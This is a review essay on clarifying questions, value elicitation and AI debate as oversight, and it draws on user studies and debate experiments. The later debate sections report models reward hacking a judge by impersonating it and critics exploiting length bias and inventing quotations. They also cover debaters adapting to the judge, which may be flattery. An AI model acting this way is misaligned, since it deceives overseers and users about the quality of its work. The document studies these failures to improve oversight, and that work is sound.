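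The system first shows a few clips that differ as much as possible. For each one, the person explains in one to three sentences whether the behaviour was respectful. GPT-4 Turbo then guesses what the person's judgements are based on, for example whether the figure stays in its own orchard. It also suggests alternatives, such as whether the figure helps to clear litter or takes other figures' apples. The person says whether the guess is right, and can explain the clips again. The system then asks about the clips on which its predictions are least certain. Finally, the conversation goes into the prompt of a language model, which serves as a personal reward model and labels new clips as respectful or not.

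The conversation took 16 minutes on average. Afterwards, participants labelled 50 clips, and Blair and colleagues used 20 of these to test the predictions. Because one label was much more common than the other, they measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of two accuracies: one on clips the participant called respectful and one on the rest. A model that always gives the same label scores 50%.

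| Information used for the predictions | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 68% |
| Only the explanations of the first clips | 59% |
| 30 clips labelled by the same person | 59% |
| The same number of labels from each of the participants, pooled | 48% |

The last two rows are for small neural networks, which usually need far more examples than these had. The pooled network's result is still informative, because it was trained on everyone's labels and did no better than guessing. Participants had very different ideas of respect. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.34 on a scale where 1 is perfect. One participant cared only about whether the figure stayed in its own orchard, while three others each considered seven features. Only one pair of participants relied on the same set of features.

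These people watched the same clips and knew the same facts, so a model could predict each person's answers only by learning how their standards differed. The study is therefore more direct evidence of value learning than most work on clarifying questions. However, 68% accuracy is modest for a world this simple.

Blair and colleagues credit the improvement from 59% to 68% to structured reflection, but their comparison doesn't isolate its effect. The weaker version lacked both the discussion of reasons and the person's answers about the most uncertain clips, so it had less information. Participants also labelled the test clips after the system had suggested other things they might consider. Someone who had never thought about litter might have started to take it into account, and a model that had read the whole conversation would have that information. In that case, the questions would have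 helped to form the person's standard instead of revealing one they already held, though that may be exactly what Marta needs.

A second study, with only nine participants, used dilemmas in which a self-driving car must either stay on course or swerve, with different victims in each case. Blair and colleagues report that, across the two studies, their system captured people's individual definitions more accurately than the systems they compared it with.

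### When clarification makes a word less clear

*Let Me Clarify* tries to measure how much words like "respectful" leave open to interpretation. It calls a description soft if it allows many valid interpretations. In its first study, 62 participants explained how they would interpret some descriptions of school essays and rated how soft others were. Descriptions that received more distinct interpretations were generally rated softer, with a correlation of 0.73.

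Participants also rated softness during short written dialogues. When each turn made the description more specific, the average rating fell by 1.94 points on a five-point scale. When a turn introduced a new aspect partway through, the rating ended 0.73 points higher than it began.

The researchers then built a tool, AttriFy, that keeps asking questions while a description is very soft. Once the description is specific enough, the tool writes a small program that measures the quality in each essay, and the user accepts, rejects or refines it. In a second experiment, 32 people spent 15 minutes with AttriFy and 15 minutes with an ordinary chat-based version that wrote programs at every step. They felt able to express what they meant with both, and none of these ratings differed significantly between the two. Sixteen people preferred the ordinary version, twelve preferred AttriFy, and four had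 no preference.

With real users, further answers made a description softer almost as often as they made it more specific. One person began with "strong reasoning", then asked for empirical evidence, credible peer-reviewed sources and a proper integration of the findings. The description's estimated softness rose from 39 to 62 on a 100-point scale. The person had explained themselves better, but each new requirement was itself open to interpretation. The same could happen if Marta said that care should count. The assistant would then need to know whether paying for a nurse is care, and whether a daughter who phoned every evening provided as much care as a son who lived nearby.

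People accepted about nine in ten of the programs, but many were crude. When the researchers ran them on 200 essays, 63% relied mostly on fixed lists of words, and 38% gave a score of zero to more than half of the essays. A zero can be correct, but a list of words is unlikely to capture what a teacher means by originality. The researchers recorded how people felt and what they accepted, but didn't ask them to score new essays and compare their scores with the programs', so the experiment can't show whether AttriFy's questions led to better measures. The researchers plan to have independent annotators compare the programs with what participants said they wanted, which would address part of the problem.

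### Interviews meant to guide a model for many people

All of these experiments used a person's answers only to serve that person. A model that advises everyone needs a way to combine people's values, and the pooled network's failure in the respect study suggests that counting verdicts may not be enough. The moral graph, from *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (2024), is an attempt to combine the values behind the verdicts.

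The study used a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive requests, including one for advice about abortion. A language model interviewed participants about what an AI system should consider when it responds, and helped them state the underlying value. Participants then judged which value in each pair was wiser, and where enough of them agreed, a link to that value from the other was added to the graph.

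Suppose Marta had made the request. Some people would say that the assistant should make sure nobody feels cheated, and others that it should recognise what each child gave up for their father. If most people on both sides agreed that the second value was wiser here, the graph would point to it, even if more people had started with the first. This differs from a vote because people can endorse a value they didn't propose.

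Most participants (89.1%) felt that the process represented them well, and about as many thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value had not come out as the wisest. That is striking agreement on a subject like abortion. But these are ratings of the process, and people in Handa and colleagues' experiment also felt that their preferences were well covered until they saw the test cases. The study elicited and reconciled values but left training a model on the graph to later work, so it couldn't show whether a model guided by the graph would give better advice.

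One way to find out would be to leave a request out of the interviews, have participants choose between possible replies to it, and check whether the graph predicts their choices better than a simple vote. Even then, those choices might be an imperfect test of what participants wanted the model to learn. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often rose to the top although nobody had named these people as experts in advance, so participants may have been endorsing wisdom that they recognised in others but would not have applied themselves.

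## Experiments on how questions affect the people who answer

A clarifying question can affect the person who answers it as well as the model. After Marta tells her assistant that the brother who nursed their father should choose first, she may read the letter it drafts more closely to check whether it reflects her answer. Or she may assume the assistant has understood her and send the letter after a glance. Her corrections may be the only sign that the model has misunderstood her, so it matters which reaction is more common.

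### The smart lock and the late bracket

In the experiment in *Is That Clear?*, 180 people each made three everyday decisions with an assistant. The decisions came from a set of six that included buying a car and renting an apartment. Half of the people answered two questions before the assistant replied, and the other half got a reply straight away.

In one scenario, the participant wants a smart lock so that a neighbour can look after the cat. The instructions set three requirements: the lock must come with a keypad, it must be installed within a week, and the neighbour must be able to get in every day from the 12th to the 22nd. Each requirement is paired with a preference that the instructions don't specify. For the installation, the assistant asks whether the participant would rather fit the lock themselves or pay someone to do it.

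Suppose the participant chooses to fit it. A correct reply recommends fitting it and says the job can be finished within five days. The faulty reply makes the same recommendation but adds that the mounting bracket takes two weeks to arrive. This fits the preference the participant just expressed but misses the deadline they gave at the start.

Everyone received one correct reply and two replies that each broke one requirement. For people who answered questions, one broken requirement concerned a topic the assistant had asked about, and the other concerned the one topic it hadn't. The requirements were shown next to the chat, so participants could find either mistake by checking the reply against them. They then accepted the reply unchanged or marked the paragraphs they wanted changed and wrote a request. The researchers had prepared every paragraph in advance so that they could show both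 groups the same mistakes. They chose broken requirements because people had some chance of finding them. In a pilot with 21 people, six found a broken requirement and only one found a factual error.

### What people accepted and what they missed

| | No questions | Two questions | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt the assistant understood what mattered to them (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 | Yes |
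| Satisfaction (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 | Yes |
| Felt they needed to double-check (out of 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 | Yes |
| Time spent reviewing a reply | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds | Yes |
| Replies for which they opened a source | 46% | 37% | No |
| Correct replies accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% | Yes |
| Faulty replies accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% | Yes |
| Faulty replies where their request described the mistake | 38% | 30% | No |
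| Faulty replies where they later said they had noticed it | 50% | 40% | No |

People who had answered questions accepted a third more of the faulty replies than the other group did. They also accepted more of the correct ones, by a similar margin, so they asked for fewer changes but were about as good at telling the two apart. How much harm this does depends on how often the assistant is wrong. Two in three replies in the experiment contained a mistake. If the same acceptance rates held for an assistant that is right nine times in ten, out of every 100 replies people would accept about 14 more correct ones and only one more faulty one.

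Some of the extra acceptance was also deserved, because without questions the assistant's replies followed one of the two options at random, which gave people more to object to. People asked for a different option as a matter of taste in 19% of cases without questions and 11% after questions. Someone who rejected a faulty reply for that reason hadn't necessarily seen the mistake. The last two rows of the table measure more directly whether people spotted the mistakes, and the differences in those rows could be due to chance.

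A comparison among the people who answered questions gives better evidence that questions can make mistakes easier to miss. These people accepted 60% of the faulty replies when the mistake was in the topic the assistant had asked about and 43% when it was in the other topic. Their requests described the mistake in 23% of cases when it was in the topic asked about and 37% when it was not. Both differences were significant. They later said they had noticed the mistake in 37% and 43% of cases respectively, but this difference was not significant. For the topic without a question, the results were close to those of the group that answered no questions. People read the whole reply faster after answering questions, but they seem to have accepted more mistakes only in the topics they had been asked about.

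Trust in the assistant did not differ significantly between the groups, although 81% of those who answered questions agreed that being asked had made them trust the reply more. People were checking less, but a developer who monitored only trust ratings would not have noticed.

These results come from one experiment, and some of them only just reached significance (p = 0.034 for accepting faulty replies). Participants also faced no real consequences if the bracket was late, and people may check more carefully when they have something to lose.

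### Why an answered question may feel settled

The researchers' main explanation comes from the study of conversation. People use questions, answers and acknowledgements to establish that they have understood each other well enough to go on, which linguists call grounding. When someone says they would rather fit the lock themselves and then reads a reply about doing so, the installation feels dealt with. The deadline belongs to the same topic, so it may seem settled too, although the exchange never covered it. This would explain why people felt less need to double-check even though their general trust had not changed.

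The reply's content may matter more than the act of answering questions. Paragraphs on topics the assistant had asked about always matched the person's choice, while the remaining paragraph followed an option picked at random. A plan that suits someone's taste may look well thought out even if nobody asked them about it. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the people who answered questions also got the tailored replies. Separating them would take two more groups. One would answer questions and then get a reply not based on their answers. The other would get a tailored reply without being asked questions in the conversation, perhaps based on a form they had filled in a week earlier.

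Familiarity could explain some of the time saved, since people who have already thought about installation can read a paragraph on it faster. But it doesn't readily explain why they accepted more mistakes there. One might instead expect a question to draw attention to its topic and make people examine it more closely, a possibility the researchers had considered before they began.

### Good and bad questions in web search

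The questions about locks and apartments were all reasonable. Two researchers had rated three candidates for each topic and kept the best, and participants rated the usefulness of the ones they saw at about 8 out of 10 on average. Deployed systems will sometimes ask worse questions. In *Users Meet Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2023) varied the quality of the questions a search engine asked. Good questions helped people find relevant information and made them more satisfied. Poor and middling questions did harm, and people might have been better off without them. *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* (2024) found that specific questions work better than generic ones, and that short, ambiguous searches benefit significantly from clarification.

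*Asking Clarifying Questions*, by Zou, Sun and colleagues, describes a related experiment with several questions in a row. In one task, 89 people could look for information about Bellevue, Washington, where they were supposedly going on holiday. A good question was "Which Bellevue are you interested in?", with five places to choose from. A middling one asked whether they needed information about Bellevue in Nebraska, and a poor one asked what they would like to know about Bellevue Hospital in New York. The table gives averages for each search session.

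| Questions shown | Satisfaction (out of 5) | People who found it helpful | Relevant pages found | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.33 | 25% | 1.86 | 67 seconds |
| Only poor ones | 3.00 | 22% | 2.17 | 69 seconds |
| Only middling ones | 3.63 | 50% | 1.58 | 56 seconds |
| Only good ones | 3.65 | 72% | 2.96 | 90 seconds |
| One with every search, including poor ones | 3.17 | 52% | 2.30 | 102 seconds |

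The groups that saw questions did not differ significantly from the group without questions in pages found or time taken, so the table shows tendencies at most. These tendencies suggest that ratings can easily diverge from performance. Twice as many people found the system helpful when every search came with a question as when there were no questions, but those who saw a question every time found relevant pages more slowly, at about 1.3 a minute instead of 1.7. People who saw only middling questions were more satisfied than people who saw none, but found slightly fewer relevant pages.

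An answer also doesn't prove that the question was worth asking. People clicked on an answer to about a quarter of the poor questions, including ones about the wrong city. In an earlier experiment with a shopping system, *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (Zou, Kanoulas and Liu, 2020) tested whether people are willing and able to answer clarifying questions. Participants sometimes gave wrong answers, although most systems of this kind are built on the assumption that people answer correctly.

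### Whether being asked changes what people do

A question might also affect a person beyond their immediate reply. Psychologists use the term "question-behaviour effect" for cases where asking people about a behaviour changes how they act. In one study, asking students whether they intended to exercise raised the share who reported exercising, when surveyed two months later, from 14% to 26%.

*The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 tests of whether such questions change behavior. The average effect was 0.24 standard deviations, which would raise the share of people who do something from 50% to about 60%. But studies that find an effect are easier to publish, and correcting for this lowered the estimate to 0.15. The effect was also weaker in everyday settings (0.17) than in laboratories (0.38).

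The evidence from health trials is weaker still. Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020), in *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, combined 43 randomised trials and found an average effect of 0.06, enough to raise the share of people who do something from 50% to about 52%. The six trials whose researchers had registered their plans beforehand, with 59,053 participants in total, together showed no detectable effect (−0.02, 95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.04). The largest of these, on screening for bowel cancer, had 39,538 participants.

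Single studies can find much larger effects than the average. *Using the question-behavior effect to change multiple health behaviors* mentions a study in which questions about alcohol reduced people's drinking by 18% a year later. Across the eight trials on drinking that Miles and colleagues combined, the effect was 0.03 and could well be zero.

It is also unclear how the effect would work. One theory is that a question brings people's existing attitude to mind. Another is that people want to avoid acting against what they have just said, and a third is that imagining an action makes it come more easily later. Wood and colleagues found little support for any of these.

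In most of these studies, researchers ask people whether they will do something familiar, such as exercise or give blood. Marta's assistant instead asks how she weighs one consideration against another, so the results apply only loosely to its questions. They do suggest that a single neutral question rarely changes an established habit much. A view that someone is still forming may be easier to change.

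### Judgements formed while answering

Many psychologists think that people often construct a preference when asked for it, from whatever comes to mind, instead of retrieving one they already had. If so, the way a question directs someone's memory could affect the preference they report. A well-known 1991 experiment by Schwarz and colleagues seemed to show this effect in people's judgements of themselves. They asked participants to recall either a few or many examples of their own assertive behaviour. Those who had to recall many rated themselves as less assertive, apparently because they found it hard to think of enough examples and took the difficulty as a sign that they weren't very assertive.

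By the same logic, asking Marta for ten reasons to favour the brother who nursed their father might convince her that she has hardly any, while asking for two might strengthen her view. An assistant that scored higher when she chose equal shares would have a reason to ask for ten.

But this finding has not held up well. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) describes a 2018 meta-analysis that put the effect at about 0.4 even after correcting for publication bias. Yet a replication in a large, nationally representative sample failed, and so did the first preregistered one. Large replications planned in advance deserve more weight than an average of many small studies, because statistical corrections can't reliably remove all publication bias.

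The broader idea of constructed preferences doesn't depend on this one effect. The two people in the kidney interviews who changed their minds when asked for their reasons may have been constructing their preferences as they answered. This is a practical difficulty for designers because a constructed answer looks exactly like a retrieved one. Asking again some days later, in different words, would at least show whether the answer lasts.

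### Fewer corrections where the model has asked

For a system that learns from corrections, people checking less is probably a bigger problem than these small changes in behaviour. Suppose developers treat every reply that people accept as a good example, and use complaints to find out what went wrong. At the rates in *Is That Clear?*, if 100 replies had a mistake in a topic the assistant had asked about, people would accept 60 and describe the mistake in 23. If the mistake were in the other topic, they would accept 43 and describe it in 37. A developer who counted complaints would conclude that the assistant made nearly 40% fewer mistakes on the topics it asked about, when it made just as many.

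A well-designed learner makes this worse because it asks about the things it is least sure of, when they affect what it should do. People would then check least carefully where the model most needs correction.

Suppose Marta says that she and her brothers should each keep one of their father's paintings. The assistant then asks whether caregiving should count, and she says yes. It proposes a plan in which the brother who nursed their father chooses first and takes all the paintings. Marta recognises her answer in the plan and approves it. If the assistant treats her approval as evidence, it will conclude that caregiving matters more to her than everyone having something to remember their father by, though she never said so.

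Developers also can't count on vague doubts to produce corrections. At the end of the lock experiment, the researchers explained each mistake and asked participants whether they had noticed it. When participants said they had only suspected that something was wrong, they had accepted the faulty paragraph 90% of the time, about as often as when they had noticed nothing (92%). When they said they had seen the exact mistake, they had still accepted the paragraph 24% of the time. Their memories may be unreliable, since they had just heard what the mistake was.

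Participants were also checking requirements the researchers had given them, and Marta may check her own requirements more carefully. But many mistakes about values break no stated requirement, so she would have no list to compare the letter with.

The researchers suggest that an assistant should check its own reply most thoroughly on the topics it has asked about, since users are likely to check those least. It could also show which requirements it has verified and which parts of the reply rest on assumptions. Just marking a topic as covered might make people check it even less. The researchers haven't tested these ideas. Developers can avoid part of the problem by collecting some held-out judgements, in which a person decides a new case before seeing the model's answer and so can't simply accept that answer.

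### Questions that make people look again

Questions can also make people think, which is the best reply to these objections. Many participants in Li and colleagues' interviews said that GPT-4 had raised considerations they hadn't thought of. If a question leads Marta to realise that caregiving matters to her, her later decisions may be better by her own standards, and that could justify a slightly less careful reading of one letter.

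*Is That Clear?* cites work by Danry and colleagues in which people were better at recognising flawed claims when an AI system phrased its explanations as questions than when it gave ordinary explanations. It also cites studies in which features designed to make people deliberate reduced their overreliance on AI advice, but people rated those features less favourably. Questions that improve oversight may therefore lower the ratings that developers use to decide which questions to keep.

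The search experiments offer weaker support. Zou and colleagues found that people tended to spend longer on a page of results if the question before the current one had been good. When the current question was also good, they spent 31 seconds on the page if the previous one had been good and 18 if it had been poor. But people who saw no questions spent 47 seconds on each page, so even good questions may have led to less reading per page. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because each answer brought up a new page of results, so people with questions had more pages to get through.

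The effect of a question probably depends heavily on what it asks the person to do. In the lock scenario, people picked one of two options and then left the work to the assistant. In Danry and colleagues' study, people read a claim along with a question that invited them to examine it. An assistant could ask similar questions after drafting a reply. The paper on the lock experiment proposes asking users to compare a suggested schedule with their requirements. Marta's assistant could point out that one brother would get all the paintings and ask whether she is happy with that. She would have to look at the plan to answer, and her answer would tell the assistant something about her values.

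Such questions take effort, so the researchers would ask them only about the parts of a reply that are worth a second look. If Marta's assistant asked one after every draft, she would probably soon click "yes" without reading it.

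## Debate as a way to put questions to human judges

Debate is an oversight method in which two models argue for different answers before a judge who knows less than they do. It is meant for cases where someone can't tell whether a draft is good even after reading it carefully. For example, Marta may want her indebted brother to have the car without knowing that his creditors could then seize it.

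Debate grew out of the same idea as clarifying questions. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) propose aligning AI with human values by asking people many questions about what they want and training on the answers, much as in RLHF. People answer some of these questions badly because they are biased, lack the relevant knowledge or can't think the problem through. Irving and Askell therefore suggest asking people which of two options they prefer in light of an argument, and using debate to produce the arguments.

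### How the game works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, had proposed the method a year earlier. One round of training goes like this:

1. Two models, Alice and Bob, receive a question, such as where someone should go on holiday.
2. Each gives an answer. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali.
3. They take turns making short statements. Alice points out that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks.
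4. A person reads the exchange and decides which model gave the most true and useful information.
5. The winner's reward is the loser's loss, so training pushes each model towards whatever wins debates.

Because judges' time is expensive, developers can train a reward model to predict their verdicts and use it to judge most of the debates. After training, the debating model can answer questions without holding a debate.

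The case for honest play depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to defend every part of a false argument, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw. Suppose Alice gives a wrong figure for the number of primes below a million. Bob asks how many are in each half of the range, and at least one of her two figures must be wrong. He picks that half, she splits it again, and after about 20 steps they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check. Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect debaters, a judge capable only of quick checks could settle any question in a very large class, which includes the best move in a long board game. They present this result as an analogy and leave it to experiments to find out whether lying is harder in front of people.

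The argument fails if Bob can't find the flaw. In 2019, researchers at OpenAI staged debates between people about physics puzzles. One dishonest debater used Bernoulli's principle to argue that one pipe would squirt water further than another. The honest debater was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't say where the mistake was. If an argument has 1,024 steps, one of them false, Bob can lead the judge to the false step in ten rounds, provided he knows at each stage which half contains it. If he has to guess, he will find it in only one debate in 1,024, and the judge will usually accept the argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2025, but it works only if small changes in the probabilities involved don't change the result.

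### Which way the information flows

In a debate, the models give the judge information, such as how long it takes to get a passport or what creditors can claim, whereas a clarifying question asks the person to give the model information. The judge's verdict also tells the models something, but a choice between two answers conveys at most one bit, and it depends on both what the judge believes about the facts and what she values. Suppose Marta chooses the plan that gives the car to the brother who nursed their father, because she has just learned about the creditors. Her verdict then reveals almost nothing about how she weighs care against need.

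Irving and Askell say that debate produces interesting results only when the debaters know more than the judge, since otherwise direct questions are enough. The models may well know more than Marta about debt law, but she knows her own values better than they do. In Irving and Askell's version of the holiday example, the assistant already knows people's values. One debater objects that Bali is too hot, and the other replies, "You prefer too hot to too cold." If that were false, the judge could vote against the second debater, but the basic game gives the judge no turn to say what she does prefer.

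### When judges and opponents can ask

Irving and Askell describe two early, informal debates between experts in theoretical computer science that show what can go wrong when the judge stays quiet. In the first, the judge hardly took part and picked the liar because of a misunderstanding about the question. The honest debater could easily have cleared this up, but didn't know what the judge was thinking. In the second, the judge could comment and ask questions throughout. That judge and the people who later read the transcript all identified the honest debater. Irving and Askell don't treat these debates as real data, but one clarifying question might have prevented the first judge's mistake.

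The OpenAI researchers who used physics puzzles wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. Free-form debates missed this target, even with capable judges who could talk to the debaters and spent about an hour, partly because dishonest debaters exploited vague words. For example, a debater might claim that there are five primes between 0 and 10, with three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. They list 2, 3 and 5 if challenged on the first half, and 5 and 7 if challenged on the second.

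The researchers' solution was cross-examination. A debater may question an earlier copy of the opponent, which hasn't seen the rest of the debate, and quote its answer to the judge. Here the debater would ask whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If the copies always say yes, the total is wrong because the opponent has counted 5 twice. If they always say no, the second half contains only one prime. If their answers vary, the judge sees the contradiction. People can't copy themselves, so the researchers suggested substitutes such as sending a teammate out of the room, though they hadn't tried that one. They found cross-examination promising in several practice debates but didn't report how often judges then reached the right answer.

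Cross-examination settles what a debater means, but not what the person who asked the original question means. One of its developers thought the meaning of that question would have to depend on how the person clarifies it, but was unsure whether the clarification should take into account things the person didn't know when they asked. The same difficulty arises when Marta forms a view only while answering.

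In the experiment by Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, judges could question the debaters in every round. The task was to choose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story that the debaters had read and the judge had not. After each round, the judge wrote comments or questions, gave a probability for each answer, and either stopped or paid a small penalty to continue. The judge's score was

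S = log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where *p* is the final probability of the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who wants the highest expected score should go on only while another round promises more than 0.05 bits of information gain. This is the same comparison a model makes when it weighs a question against the burden of asking it.

Judges were right in 84% of debates between people. When they could question only a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, they were right in 74% of cases. They could ask questions in both conditions, so the difference came from having someone argue the other side. In 52% of the mistakes with a single adviser, the judge had failed to extract key evidence from an adviser who was hiding it. Asking questions is evidently not enough when the person answering wants to mislead. In a third of the debates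 that judges got wrong, they stopped too soon, either after one round or immediately after changing their minds, before either debater could respond.

### Asking Marta before the debate

Michael and colleagues point out that their story questions had an answer key, whereas a deployed system would have to interpret an ambiguous question based on the user's situation, values and goals. They suggest letting the debaters get this information from the judge before committing to an answer.

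Alice might begin by telling Marta about another family, in which one daughter nursed her mother and the other is in debt, and asking which daughter should choose first. Marta picks the one who did the nursing. Bob asks whether every child should keep something to remember the parent by, and she says yes. Alice then proposes that the brother who nursed their father choose first from everything. Bob proposes the same order, but with one painting set aside for each sibling. He points out that Alice's plan could leave Marta without a painting, despite her answer to his question. Alice replies that creditors could claim the indebted brother's painting if it is valuable. In this exchange, the models learn what Marta cares about while telling her what each plan could lead to.

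An opponent would be especially useful here because people tend to check a reply less carefully on topics they have already been asked about. Bob has a reason to read Alice's plan closely even if Marta doesn't. But each model also has a reason to ask questions that favour its own plan. Alice could object to Bob's leading questions, though she might not convince Marta. Michael and colleagues warn that debaters could persuade a judge to accept a framing that leads to an answer against the judge's interests.

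They did not test questions and debate together, and neither did the later debate experiments by Khan, Kenton, Carro and their colleagues. A test could compare questions alone, debate alone and both by how well each predicts a person's held-out judgements. Participants would have to make some of those judgements before the debate, because a persuasive debater might otherwise change their values and then predict them correctly.

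### Whether debate helps judges

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), language models debated texts that only they could see. Making the debaters more persuasive helped the judges find the truth. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used no hidden text in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of little-known scientific and technical questions, and chose the judges so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic.

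| Experiment | Debaters | Judges | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 74% (single adviser) | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 80% (single adviser) | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | Language models | People | 60% (simple baseline) | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | Language models | Language models | 48% (simple baseline) | 76% |
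| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | People | 41.3% (before the debate) | 57.6% |

The baselines differ, so the gains are not directly comparable. Hidden texts also give debate an advantage, because the judge has no other way to learn what they contain. A 2024 study by Kenton and others found that when no information was hidden from judges, they did not consistently do better with debate than by answering directly.

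The result from Carro and colleagues is therefore encouraging, although 57.6% is not much better than a coin toss between two answers. A single adviser brought no improvement. In another part of the study, participants read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same topic. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. Carro and colleagues write that the benefit carried over, but the difference was far from statistically significant (p = 1.0). It is still unclear whether a debate about one case improves someone's judgement of the next.

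People's existing beliefs seem to reduce the benefit of debate but not eliminate it. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged statements about COVID-19 and climate change. Their judgments were 4 to 10% more accurate with debate than with a single adviser. On COVID-19, accuracy rose by up to 15.2% among people with mainstream views and by 4.7% among sceptics who had initially misjudged the statements.

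Results with AI judges are mixed. In one setting Carro and colleagues tested, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall was not significant. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate helped on code and logic problems once the weaker judge was above a certain level of ability. Irving and Askell had expected something similar with human judges, that debate might amplify their strengths or biases depending on how good they were to begin with.

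### Training models by debate

Most of these experiments used debate only to help a judge decide. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used it to train a model, with a weaker model as the judge. One model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, learns to play both debaters, Alice and Bob. Alice solves a competition-style maths problem, Bob criticises her solution, and the judge votes eight times on whether her final answer is correct. If six of the votes are that it is correct, Alice gets a reward of 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.

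Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge. Her rewards kept rising while her answers got worse, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained remarks that impersonated the judge or Bob. With Bob, the judge stayed about as accurate as before. Alice's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without debate and 77.3% when the researchers used the true answers to reward her. Debate also kept her accuracy near its peak, which is more useful because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

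The critic, Bob, was less honest than the theory would suggest. The researchers instructed it to confirm correct solutions, but it received more reward for attacking them and learned to do so. When they did not limit the length of its criticism, it won almost every time by exploiting the judge's preference for long replies. With a weaker judge, it made up quotations. Kenton and colleagues think that models trained by debate will probably learn to fool the judge unless designers restrict them. They also describe concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, in which debate training made solutions more accurate but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

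This is the best evidence so far that debate can improve training, but it comes from maths problems and an AI judge. Kenton and colleagues name value judgements among the tasks that most need such oversight, and acknowledge that debate may work differently on them. A judge may find it much harder to tell a persuasive or flattering argument from a sound one when there is no correct answer to check against.

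### Questions without an answer key

Researchers have mostly tested debate on questions with known answers because they need to know when the judge is right. Irving and Askell recommended starting this way and moving to harder, value-laden questions later. For those, they suggested treating the right answer as the one a person would give if they had all the relevant knowledge, unlimited time to think and help avoiding their biases. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. Nobody can look that answer up, and people's actual answers to hard moral questions often change from one day to the next.

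*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the team behind the science debates, did use moral dilemmas and other subjective questions. The researchers first recorded which side each of four models favoured in 145 cases. They then told each model that the judge was someone likely to disagree with it, such as a vindictive person, and let it choose which side to defend. The models tended to choose the judge's side over their own.

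If the judge is the person the model should serve, it may be right for the model to adapt to their values, but a flatterer would do the same. The experiment can't distinguish useful adaptation from flattery because the judge was another language model, which the researchers had told to be objective, and the vindictive person existed only in the description. The researchers had no held-out judgements to compare with the verdicts, so they could measure which debater won but not whether any debater had learned the judge's values.

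Irving and Askell suggest a partial way to test debate when nobody knows the right answers. They cite an experiment in which otherwise identical job applications got different response rates depending on whether the applicant's name sounded White or African American. Nobody knows which applicants an employer ought to call back, but most people agree that the name shouldn't matter, so researchers could check whether debate reduces its influence. In Marta's case, they could swap her brothers' names and see whether her verdict changes. But even if it stayed the same, she might have given caregiving more weight than she would after a week's thought, because one of the models argued well.

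## Questions asked by deployed systems

Users of a deployed system, and strangers it approaches online, can ignore its questions, whereas participants in an experiment have agreed to answer. Logs and field trials show how often systems ask questions outside the laboratory and how often people reply, but rarely whether the replies helped.

### A field trial on Instagram

One field trial did measure both. In *Socially situated artificial intelligence enables learning from human interaction* (2022), Krishna, Lee and colleagues spent eight months running an agent that posted questions under strangers' photographs on Instagram, such as "What kind of bird is this?" They used the answers to train a model that recognises what is in a picture. The agent introduced itself as a computer science research project, and paid workers checked every question before it was posted.

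The agent chose its questions with a reward that had two parts:

R = α · R_interaction + (1 − α) · R_knowledge.

*R_interaction* estimates how likely people are to give an informative answer, based on which earlier questions got one. *R_knowledge* is the image model's uncertainty, and *α* sets the balance between the two. Suppose both parts range from 0 to 1 and *α* is 0.5. "What color is the shirt?" might score 0.6 for interaction and 0.1 for knowledge, for a total of 0.35. A question about whether some tools suit a left-handed person might score 0.1 and 0.8, for a total of 0.45. "Is that a bear?" might score 0.5 and 0.6, for a total of 0.55, so the agent would ask about the bear because that question has the highest total. Multiplying the two parts would better approximate a question's value, because the model learns nothing from a question that nobody answers.

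Krishna and colleagues also ran agents with only one part of the reward. They tested the image models on 50,104 held-out questions about social media pictures.

| What the agent's reward counted | Informative answers by the end | Effect on the image model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers and knowledge | 33% of questions, up from 22% | Accuracy rose from 18.1% to 39.4% |
| Knowledge only (active learning) | 12.3% of questions | Accuracy levelled off at 31.4% |
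| Answers only | The highest rate of the agents | No useful improvement |

The agent that was rewarded only for knowledge asked long, difficult questions that people didn't want to answer. It posted about 275,000 questions and got 30,000 answers, while the agent with both rewards posted 236,000 and got 70,000. For the same number of answers, the two agents improved the image model about equally, so the combined reward was better because it got more answers.

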